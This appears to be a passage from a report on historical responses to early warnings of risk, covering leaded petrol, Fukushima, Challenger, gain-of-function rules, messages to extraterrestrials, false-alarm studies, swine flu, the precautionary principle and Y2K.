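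Recombinant DNA was useful to nearly every molecular biologist, so scientists in 1975 shared a strong interest in rules that would let them continue their work. Few laboratories want to enhance flu viruses, so most virologists would lose little from a ban on the most dangerous experiments. But a vague rule could be read broadly enough to cover their own work, which gives them reason to resist it even if they accept its purpose.

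Evidence has not narrowed the disagreement either. Tests and a long safe record let biologists relax the recombinant DNA rules, but research on enhanced viruses has no equivalent of either. Nobody can ethically test whether an enhanced virus would spread among people. Even at Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate of the risk, 50 laboratory-years would pass without a pandemic about 95 per cent of the time, so a clean record of that length would do little to show which side is right.

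Under the definitions, anyone applying for federal money must predict whether an experiment carries a substantial risk of a prohibited outcome, a possibility of one, or neither. The 2026 policy applies this test to every pathogen instead of a fixed list. A list would be easier to follow and would cause fewer disputes about ordinary work, but it would leave out dangerous viruses that nobody has thought to add.

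Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the new wording in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both had largely welcomed the 2024 rules, so the earlier critics and defenders of the research were closer to agreement then than now. COVID-19 had made the subject important to politicians, which gave it the attention Lipsitch had long wanted but also meant a new president could undo years of negotiation in a day.

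Tying the rules to funding has also made the norm easier to change and harder to extend. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety, and the Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy mostly does not reach privately funded research, except for work with certain listed pathogens and toxins. The link to funding cannot fully explain this gap, because companies voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines, which also depended on NIH grants. Those companies wanted to reassure the public about products they hoped to sell, while a private laboratory that enhances viruses may have no customers to reassure.

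In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines, the older and more successful system, with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The ban on dangerous gain-of-function research also has a gap, because it generally lets scientists design new biological agents on a computer and applies once they propose to make one. A White House office is to convene a group to monitor how artificial intelligence is changing that work.

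## Cases where warnings did not produce caution

The dispute over enhanced viruses at least led governments to write rules. Warnings about leaded petrol, a Japanese nuclear plant and the space shuttle *Challenger* reached people who could have acted on them, but changed little before the harm occurred. Scientists have also warned for about twenty years against sending messages to extraterrestrials, but no rule has followed, and there has been no sign of harm.

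### Lead in petrol

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in how the fuel burned that limited the engines' power. Lead poisoning was one of the oldest known industrial diseases, but nobody had yet exposed whole cities to small amounts of lead from car exhausts.

In October 1922, the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from leaded gasoline would probably hang low over busy roads. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*, one official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. This meant relying on trial and error with a poison that builds up in the body for years. When the Surgeon General, who heads the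 service, asked the manufacturers about the danger, Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that they had considered it seriously but had no experimental data.

Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. That year, Midgley calculated that it could capture a fifth of the petrol market and earn about $36 million a year (Kovarik, *Ethyl*, 2005). General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. General Motors and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and in 1924 the bureau agreed to let the company approve the findings before publication.

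In October 1924, five workers died and 35 fell severely ill at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Some hallucinated. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the company suspended sales. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming opened the meeting by saying that no federal law let his agency control shipments of the additive, even if it proved harmful. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, then estimated that a person in heavy traffic would breathe in about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day over a long period would almost certainly cause poisoning. Many people already absorbed lead at work, so even a small addition could make them ill.

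Henderson's best-known warning was that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* places this remark at the conference, but Rosner and Markowitz also cite a newspaper from a month earlier.

Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of it a year, and wanted proof that this was not poisonous before sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the manufacturers, put the burden of proof on the critics. He promised that the company would stop selling the fuel if anyone showed that it actually endangered the public, but argued that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinions.

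This became known as the Kehoe rule. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) cites the historian Alan Loeb's point that the rule suited the company whether or not the fuel was harmful. The company could keep selling the fuel if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years, during which the public would bear the damage.

Proof was especially hard to get because researchers had trouble finding people without lead in their bodies. Kehoe reported lead in the excreta of ten men with no known exposure, recruited in a city where nobody had sold leaded petrol. Aub objected that with modern methods he found no lead in normal people, and that he had found none in the bones of 19 of 26 amputation patients. For decades the industry maintained that some lead in the body was normal. In the 1960s and 1970s independent scientists showed that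 people carried hundreds of times more lead than their ancestors had before the industrial revolution. Comparing drivers with other city dwellers could make the effect of petrol look small because both groups had absorbed lead.

Several speakers at the conference treated two years of sales as a safety test. A Navy officer said his service had used the additive with complete success, and that sailors were so relaxed about it that he struggled to make them wash it off. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, thought 27 months of use should have revealed some poisonings if the additive were dangerous. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, though Rosner and Markowitz say this was not known at the time. Henderson replied that hardly one doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case, which, if true, meant the lack of reports was almost no evidence of safety.

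The conference asked for an expert committee. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel if proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. The committee had studied 252 men, 134 of whom drove or serviced vehicles that ran on the fuel. Even if none of the 134 had shown signs of poisoning, the true rate could have been as high as about 2 per cent (3 divided by 134). One speaker at the conference had counted about 750,000 Americans whose jobs exposed them directly to the fuel or its exhaust. Two per cent of them would be about 15,000 people. The drivers had used the fuel for only two years, and the study included no children, who turned out to be the most vulnerable.

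Howell and colleagues knew that their study of leaded petrol was too short. They warned that longer use might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to ask Congress for money to continue the work. Instead, the Public Health Service left further research to the industry, on Kehoe's advice. Sales resumed, and by the mid-1970s leaded petrol was releasing about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and a similar amount in Europe. It left the American market by 1986, sixty years after Howell and colleagues reported.

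Most public health officials in 1925 did not share Henderson's view. They were genuinely unsure how dangerous leaded petrol was, and thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm. The biologists at Asilomar also ended a moratorium without knowing how large the risk was, but they kept the experiments behind barriers, and public agencies paid for tests. With leaded petrol, the company that had the most to lose from evidence of harm controlled most of the research into its safety.

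### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, based its defences on the highest water level in the local records, which followed a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the figure. Most of the heights below come from TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* (December 2011).

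| | Metres above the local reference level |
|---|---|
| Original design height, 1960s | 3.1 |
| Revised design height, 2002 | 5.4 to 6.1 |
| Ground around reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Company's internal estimate, 2008 | About 15 |
| Flood around reactors 1 to 4, 11 March 2011 | 11.5 to 15.5 |

The 2002 revision followed a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. TEPCO responded by raising pumps and making buildings watertight, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That same year, a government earthquake research body said an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the offshore trench, including the part near Fukushima. The engineers' method did not allow for a tsunami from that part.

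In spring 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated what such an earthquake would do to the plant. In June they reported the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). He approved a plan to ask the civil engineers to review their method. The company made the request a year later, in June 2009, and its board did not discuss the estimate.

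In June 2009, Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, told a regulatory panel that it was unacceptable to ignore new evidence about the Jogan tsunami, which had struck north-eastern Japan in the ninth century. TEPCO had already run a trial calculation for a repeat of that tsunami. It then looked for Jogan sediment along the coast, found some in the north of Fukushima prefecture but none in the south, and decided it needed more research. According to a timeline TEPCO published in August 2011, it explained the matter to the nuclear regulator in March 2011. The meeting took place on 7 March, four days before the 2011 tsunami.

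The flood disabled all alternating-current power at the plant except one emergency generator. Without power to cool them, the three reactors that had been running suffered core damage.

TEPCO says that the 2008 calculation was hypothetical because there was no agreed model of the earthquake. It also points out that the real earthquake, of magnitude 9.0, was much larger than either scenario it had considered. The 2008 estimate therefore came close to the real flood partly by luck. But water well above 10 metres would reach the plant's electrical equipment whichever earthquake caused the wave. The company could have protected some of its backup power while the experts argued, much as it had raised its pumps in 2002.

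TEPCO acted on the 2002 figure, which came from an approved method, but only studied the 2008 figure, which did not. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) repeats a criticism from 2012 that nuclear operators excused themselves by saying they had met the government's standards. Standards set out what a company must do, but they are a poor guide to the size of dangers they do not cover.

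Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up a commission in October 2011 to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident independently of the bureaucracy. In July 2012 it concluded that the accident was man-made, and that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulators could have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and described the company's management as bureaucratic and lacking autonomy.

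Studying an alarming estimate is often sensible. Physicists did so before starting the Brookhaven collider, but TEPCO kept its reactors running throughout its study. If the chance of such a flood was 1 per cent a year, the chance of one during the 33 months between Muto's decision and the tsunami was about 2.7 per cent. Most delays of that length would have ended without an accident, and few people would have heard of the estimate.

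### *Challenger* and its seals

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between sections. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, and others on later flights. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, examined the damage and judged the risk acceptable because the joints had still held. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew.

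On the evening of 27 January 1986, with very cold weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A joint failed soon after ignition, and all seven crew members died.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found heat damage to the O-rings on all three earlier launches below 61°F, but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage would be only about 1.7 per cent. The engineers had this information, but the night before the launch they compared only the flights with damage, which hid most of the pattern.

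Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers around 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

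The shuttle's record gave little evidence for choosing between the two estimates. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is about 79 per cent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and more than 99.9 per cent if it is 1 in 100,000. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, which was slightly worse than the engineers had estimated.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the Challenger launch decision in a 1996 book and called the process behind it the normalization of deviance. In her account, each time a damaged seal held, NASA's staff widened the range of damage they considered normal and judged the next flight by it, without knowingly breaking their safety rules. Participants in the experiments on near misses also became bolder after a lucky escape, but NASA's staff recorded their reasoning in formal reviews, which made each decision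 look sound to the people making the next one.

Critics object that Vaughan understates the pressure managers exerted. During the final discussion before the Challenger launch, a senior manager at Thiokol, the contractor, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Kroll and colleagues cite Vaughan's work with approval, but also a book co-written by Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who opposed the launch. They conclude that a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, and that pressures at both NASA and Thiokol kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

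Vaughan's explanation best fits the years before the launch, when hardly anyone thought the damage was a reason to stop flying. It fits the final evening less well, because several engineers did not consider a launch in such cold normal. Lund testified that Thiokol usually had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly, but that this time its engineers felt they had to prove the rockets would fail, and could not. The burden of proof had moved to the people asking for caution, as it had under the Kehoe rule, though nobody had announced the change.

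### Messages to other stars

Most people who search for extraterrestrial intelligence only listen for signals. Around 2005 some of them became keen to send messages, and others feared this might attract a hostile civilisation. According to a 2006 article in *Nature* quoted by AI Impacts, the risks were small but people should take them seriously. Supporters of sending messages replied that an advanced civilisation could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway.

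The writer David Brin and others asked for a conference on the dangers, but Brin complained in 2006 that their colleagues had largely ignored them. He considered going to journalists but preferred to settle the matter among colleagues, because publicity might damage the field's reputation. Lederberg, by contrast, had taken his fears about contaminating other planets to officials and the National Academy of Sciences, which could pass them on to governments.

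In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, the closest thing to a regulator in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, drafted a principle that a body broadly representing humanity should decide whether to send messages to extraterrestrials. The principle was never adopted. In 2010 Stephen Hawking called sending messages a bad idea, and researchers debated it at the Royal Society in London without reaching agreement. The committee revised its general principles that year. They ask scientists who detect a signal to consult an international body before replying, but they do not cover sending a first message.

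Another conference in 2015 ended without a decision, and 28 scientists and business leaders called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. AI Impacts found that the dispute was still unresolved in late 2023. The most recent transmission it found listed was from 2017.

No known harm has followed from any of these messages, but this is very weak evidence that they are safe. A response from a star 50 light years away could not reach Earth until at least 100 years after the message was sent. Astronomers aimed the best-known message, sent from Arecibo in Puerto Rico in 1974, at a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away, so a reply could not arrive for some 50,000 years. People could keep sending messages without a rule for many generations and see no harm, even if the hazard is real.

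The lack of a rule against transmitting into space may not be a mistake, since a ban would achieve nothing if nobody is listening or if Earth is already easy to detect. But scientists have not agreed on this, and each group with access to a powerful enough transmitter can decide for itself.

### Who had to prove what, and who could stop

| | Burden of proof | Who would have paid for caution | Who could have stopped the activity | How people read past success |
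|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Critics had to show harm to the public | The manufacturers, and drivers who wanted the fuel | The company, states and cities, but not the federal health service | Two years of sales with no recognised public cases counted as a safety test |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Researchers had to get their earthquake model accepted | TEPCO | TEPCO and the regulator, which heard of the estimates days before the flood | The designers assumed the sea would rise no higher than in the local records |
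| *Challenger* | Engineers had to show that the seals would fail | NASA and Thiokol, through delay | NASA, or Thiokol by refusing its approval | Damaged seals that held counted as evidence of a safety margin |
| Messages to extraterrestrials | Senders need not prove anything | The few people who want to send messages | Whoever controls the transmitter | Supporters relied more on the argument that Earth is already detectable |

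In the three disasters, the organisations that would have paid for caution also had most of the say over whether the evidence was good enough. The people at risk, including children in cities, residents near the plant and the shuttle's crew, had little or no say. The space scientists who agreed to sterilise their landers had their own reason to be cautious, because contamination would have spoiled their experiments.

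Money cannot fully explain why warnings fail to produce caution, because waiting before sending a message into space would cost almost nothing. Nobody has the authority to forbid a transmission, and even if most researchers agreed to wait, a single group could still transmit. In principle, a single group could also have ignored the moratorium on recombinant DNA, but the biologists who called for it were leading figures in a field where scientists depended on each other's good opinion.

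Giving someone the power to stop an activity does little if that person can reconsider every time whether to stop it. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern makes little difference unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. A rule against launching below 53°F, written months earlier, would have spared Thiokol's engineers having to win an argument with their customer the night before a launch. Kroll and colleagues also cite research in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when co-workers saw the dissent as a formality.

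### The problem of hindsight

Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind major disasters were usually well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that collapsed in 2023. Its risk staff had run a test showing that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

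The pattern is persuasive, but choosing cases because they ended in disaster exaggerates it. Large organisations receive so many warnings that an investigator can nearly always find one that fits a given disaster. Suppose a company hears 100 serious warnings and two of them are correct. Someone who studies the two resulting accidents will find that the company knew about both hazards, but will not see the 98 warnings that were wrong. Kroll and colleagues' examples show that ignorance is often a poor excuse after an accident, but they cannot show how often warnings of the same quality turn out to be right.

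People are also more likely to remember warnings that came true. TEPCO had several tsunami estimates between 2002 and 2011, and people now remember the one that matched the flood. Henderson's forecast is famous for the same reason. The dispute about sending messages to extraterrestrials is a partial check on this bias, because no disaster drew attention to it and it is still unclear whether the warnings are right.

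A fairer test of these decisions is whether a limited precaution made sense given what people knew at the time. NASA could have waited for a warmer day. TEPCO could have waterproofed some of its backup power before the civil engineers finished their review, and the US government could have paid for the longer study its own committee requested. Each step would have been reasonable even if the warning had only a modest chance of being right, because the burden was small compared with the possible loss. Banning leaded petrol outright in 1926, or closing Fukushima Daiichi in 2008, would have needed stronger evidence.

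## Studies that compare many early warnings

To find out how often warnings are right, or how often anyone acts on them early, researchers have to collect many cases, including those most people have forgotten.

### A search for action decades ahead

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades before it arrived, when few other scientists were worried and there was no way to tell whether the work was succeeding. He gathered 20 leads from internet searches, colleagues and a bounty for suggestions. He spent about half an hour on each and rated it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

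The final score was a weighted average of seven factors, with weights totaling 44. The number of years in advance had a weight of 20, the lack of feedback 10, the complexity of the prediction 5, and the novelty of the threat 3. Severity, the specificity of the solution, and the lack of concern among other scientists each had a weight of 2.

Korzekwa found no clear example of what he was looking for, though he thought six cases might qualify after more research. None of the 19 cases he could score scored higher than his reference case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who received 7.24. Antibiotic resistance came closest with 7.11, and the supposed "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union came last with 3.22. The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which he included for comparison, scored 5.70.

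The cases fell short mainly on years in advance and on feedback, where they averaged 3.8 out of 10. People preparing for a disaster nearly always had something to learn from. New Orleans could study earlier hurricanes before Katrina, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars while fortifying the Alps. Korzekwa was unsure whether this means feedback is common everywhere or AI is an exception.

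The ranking is weak evidence, because it depends on one person's quick judgements. Korzekwa gave a range for each score, and the top of the range was on average 80 per cent higher than the bottom. For more than half the cases, the top of the range was above Szilard's score of 7.24. The ranking also depends on the weights. An action taken 20 years ahead gets 9.6 for lead time and one taken 10 years ahead gets 7.1, so the extra decade adds about 1.1 points to the final score (2.5 × 20/44). That is as large as the gap between Szilard and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ranks seven places below him. Raising a threat's severity score from 0 to 10 adds less than half a point.

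The survey also seems to have a date wrong. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make their microbes resistant to it. AI Impacts places this warning more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance. But Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin as early as 1940, and doctors reported resistant staphylococci over the next few years. Fleming said in the lecture that resistance had occasionally developed in the body. If Korzekwa counted the warning as 20 years early and the right figure is close to zero, the final score for antibiotic resistance falls from 7.11 to about 4.

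### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Szilard's case is better documented. In 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, he applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction and noted that it might produce explosions. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, he asked the War Office to keep the patent secret, but it refused. The Admiralty agreed in February 1936, after he warned that foreign powers might use the process to make bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

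Most other scientists showed little interest for at least five years, partly because the physics was speculative. After the discovery of fission in late 1938, Szilard and several colleagues, including Edward Teller, urged physicists not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. They persuaded many leading scientists and journal editors.

Szilard foresaw the danger of atomic bombs but did not try to stop every country from building them. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein also wrote to President Roosevelt to warn that Germany might make atomic bombs, and suggested that the United States pursue them. Secrecy was meant to slow Germany down while the United States went ahead. The first bomb exploded 11 years after Szilard filed the patent, so even Korzekwa's best case was not decades ahead of the event, although Szilard may have expected a longer wait.

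### Counting false alarms

For the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), specialists in particular hazards dated the early warnings, traced how people used or ignored them, and described the costs. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but got no suitable ones. The second volume added a chapter on false alarms and, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, 20 case studies.

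For that chapter, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, compiled 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not there. Their full list gives these totals:

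| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| People raised an alarm but governments did not regulate | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The precaution would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
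| Governments acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They found four false alarms in 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, but that figure counts every undecided case as not a false alarm. Of the 32 cases where they judged the original risk either real or absent, one in eight was a false alarm. If governments had regulated all the undecided cases and every one turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 36 in 64, or 56 per cent.

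Their standards also make a false alarm hard to establish, because proving that something is harmless usually takes much longer than raising a doubt about it. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that an earlier publication of the same count labelled some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. This could explain why so few false alarms turned up.

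The list came mostly from a few books by critics of regulation, so a pointless rule that nobody wrote a book about would be missing from it. It can show how well those critics chose their examples, and many of their choices were poor, but it cannot be used to estimate what share of all precautions are needless.

### Swine flu in 1976

Of the four false alarms, the one that did the most harm to people began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one of them died. The cause was a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Flu specialists had no wider outbreak to study, but the new virus fitted several of their theories. According to one, major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due within a few years. The specialists also knew of no new strain that had appeared without causing a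 major epidemic.

President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said later. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The swine flu did not return that winter. Compensation and legal costs from more than 4,100 lawsuits probably added about $100 million to the bill.

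Ford's decision is easier to defend than its result. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States about $3.9 billion. A $135 million programme that prevented such a loss would be worth the money if the chance of a pandemic was more than about 3.5 per cent, or 7 per cent if the vaccine prevented only half the loss. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which nobody had foreseen.

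Officials gave less thought to the smaller precaution of making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. A member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested this, but the committee never debated it properly. Some members reportedly discussed it during a break and decided that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. They may have been right, but because no pandemic came, stockpiling would have spared people the vaccine's injuries.

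Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms can bring benefits, and point out that this one led the United States to set up a national disease surveillance system. The system is a benefit, but the government could have set it up without vaccinating anyone.

### Risks on both sides

The vaccine's side effects illustrate Sunstein's objection that precautions carry risks of their own. His most detailed example is a proposal to cut the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. The cost might force some local water companies to close, and their customers might then dig private wells that contained even more arsenic.

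The spending might also cause deaths, because people with less money tend to have worse health. Sunstein cites two estimates: one death for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, or one for every $15 million. At those rates, $200 million would lead to between 13 and 28 deaths. He stresses that researchers dispute this effect. If the effect is real, the arsenic rule might prevent about a hundred deaths a year, or it might cause more deaths than it prevents. The strong precautionary principle would then forbid both adopting the rule and rejecting it, as it does with new medicines.

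In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, feel losses more keenly than missed benefits, and tend to assume that nature is harmless. Some of the historical cases support him. Engineers refused to seal the Apollo capsule because the heat might have killed the crew, and some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs turned out to warm the climate.

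To avoid the contradiction, defenders of the principle have tried applying it only to risks supported by a minimum amount of evidence. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that this fails whenever the evidence for the precaution's own harms also meets that minimum. He turns instead to proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the risk. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel's version of proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not both recommend a precaution and recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions.

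In the late 1970s, for example, scientists found that nitrites, which preserve cured meat, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. A ban would have failed the consistency test, because removing nitrites also posed a plausible risk to health. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the compounds.

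Steel's reply answers the charge that the principle must always contradict itself. It helps less when every available precaution has serious risks, or when nobody can estimate the harm the principle is supposed to prevent. For a hazard that no one has experienced, people usually know a precaution's drawbacks much better than its benefits, which gives opponents an advantage when the two are compared. In practice Steel and Sunstein hold similar positions, since Sunstein supports precautions with small drawbacks against uncertain risks and objects only to a rule that ignores those drawbacks.

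### The year 2000 repairs

Looking at people who went without a precaution is one way to find out whether it was needed. The year 2000 computer problem allows a rough version of this test because some countries did much more than others to repair their programs.

Estimates of worldwide Y2K spending range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, according to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste*. Some American nuclear power plants still had minor faults, and a Pentagon satellite intelligence system was out of action for a few hours, Baptist Press reported. But some countries that had prepared poorly also seemed to avoid serious problems. *Y2K Aftermath*, from the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

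This suggests that much of the money was unnecessary, but the comparison has flaws. The countries that spent little may have relied less on computers, while the United States had about a quarter of the world's computers. Nobody knew very well which countries were prepared, either. Before 2000, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that it was very difficult to get acceptable assessments from other countries.

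Some failures may also have gone unreported. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said there had been more problems overseas than the press reported, because many people were too embarrassed to mention them, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Bennett had spent years warning about the problem, which gave him a reason to think so. Countries that started late could also get help from others. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under United Nations auspices in February 1999, worked with officials in more than 170 countries, according to its final report (2000).

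Even a fair comparison would mostly show whether the last part of the spending was worthwhile. Suppose a company spends its first million dollars repairing its payroll and billing, and its next nine million checking equipment that hardly matters. A company that spends only the first million will do almost as well, but one that spends nothing may be unable to pay its staff. The experience of the less prepared countries is therefore good evidence that richer ones spent too much, but not that they could safely have done nothing. Slate found that no government, private or academic body had later studied whether the money was well spent.

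The year 2000 problem was also an easy hazard to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and engineers could test a computer in advance by setting its clock forward. People worried about a laboratory-made pandemic have no such feedback before the harm occurs.

### The cases side by side

| Case and response | Substitute for experience | Who paid for caution | Alternatives | Enforcement | Competitive pressure | What later proved true |
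|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test: calculation beforehand | Theory with pessimistic assumptions | Almost nobody, since the result allowed the test | More study before the test | Physicists' own judgement | Very high, in wartime | The air could not ignite |
| Brookhaven collider: safety review | Theory and natural collisions | The laboratory, slightly | Delay for a fuller review | The laboratory's director | Low | No sign of danger |
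| Planetary protection: rules before any landing | Analogy with invasive species | Space agencies | Cleaning, or aiming to miss | Agency rules and a treaty without inspections | High, but both rivals agreed | The Moon samples were harmless; Mars is uncertain |
| Recombinant DNA: halt, then containment | Analogy with viruses, then tests | The biologists who asked for it | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria | Colleagues' opinion, then funding rules | Moderate | The feared dangers were almost absent |
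| Mirror life: call not to create it | Theory about immunity | Very few researchers | Making the useful molecules chemically | US funding rules | Low so far | Unknown |
| CFCs: treaty after the ozone hole | Chemical theory and air measurements | Producers and users | Substitute chemicals | Treaty | Eased by shared limits | The danger was real |
| Enhanced viruses: pauses and changing rules | Near misses and infection records | A few virologists, and others if rules are vague | Disputed | Funding rules | Some scientific rivalry | Unknown |
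| Leaded petrol: brief suspension | Poisonings at work | Manufacturers and drivers | Alcohol blends | No federal power over sales | High | The danger was real |
| Fukushima Daiichi: further study | Earthquake models and old sediments | TEPCO | Waterproof backup power | A regulator that heard too late | Low, for a regional utility | The danger was real |
| *Challenger*: launch went ahead | Damage on earlier flights | NASA and Thiokol | Waiting for a warmer day | NASA's own reviews | Pressure to keep to the schedule | The danger was real |
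| Messages to extraterrestrials: no rule | Speculation about other civilisations | The few people who want to send them | Listening only | None | Low | Unknown |
| Year 2000 problem: worldwide repairs | Known faults and tests | Most organisations with computers | Repair or replacement | Mostly self-interest | Low, since all had the same deadline | The faults were real; their likely effect is disputed |

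Competition does not distinguish the cautious cases from the others very well. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted rules on sterilising spacecraft in the middle of the space race, while TEPCO had little competition and still put off protecting its plant. Having alternatives does not distinguish them either. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, and the oil industry could have used alcohol to stop engines from knocking.

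Who had to bear the burden of caution is a better guide to whether a warning was heeded. Recombinant DNA researchers and space scientists asked for limits on their own work, whereas TEPCO, NASA and the makers of leaded petrol doubted the warnings and would have had to bear the burden of heeding them. The limits on CFCs did impose costs on industries that had not asked for them, but governments agreed to the limits only after scientists had found the ozone hole.

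Enforcement may be as much a result of caution as a cause of it. Biologists followed the 1974 moratorium although nobody could compel them to, and NIH made containment a condition of its grants only after the biologists had agreed on it.

The last column shows that when people acted on theory or analogy alone, the danger usually turned out to be absent or is still unknown, whereas the dangers they did not act on were often real. This does not make caution a sign of a false alarm, because disasters make ignored warnings famous, and when a precaution works, the proof that it was needed may never appear. Still, the table has hardly any examples of people stopping a real danger before it had done any harm. The year 2000 repairs come closest, and engineers had the advantage of being able to test the fault.

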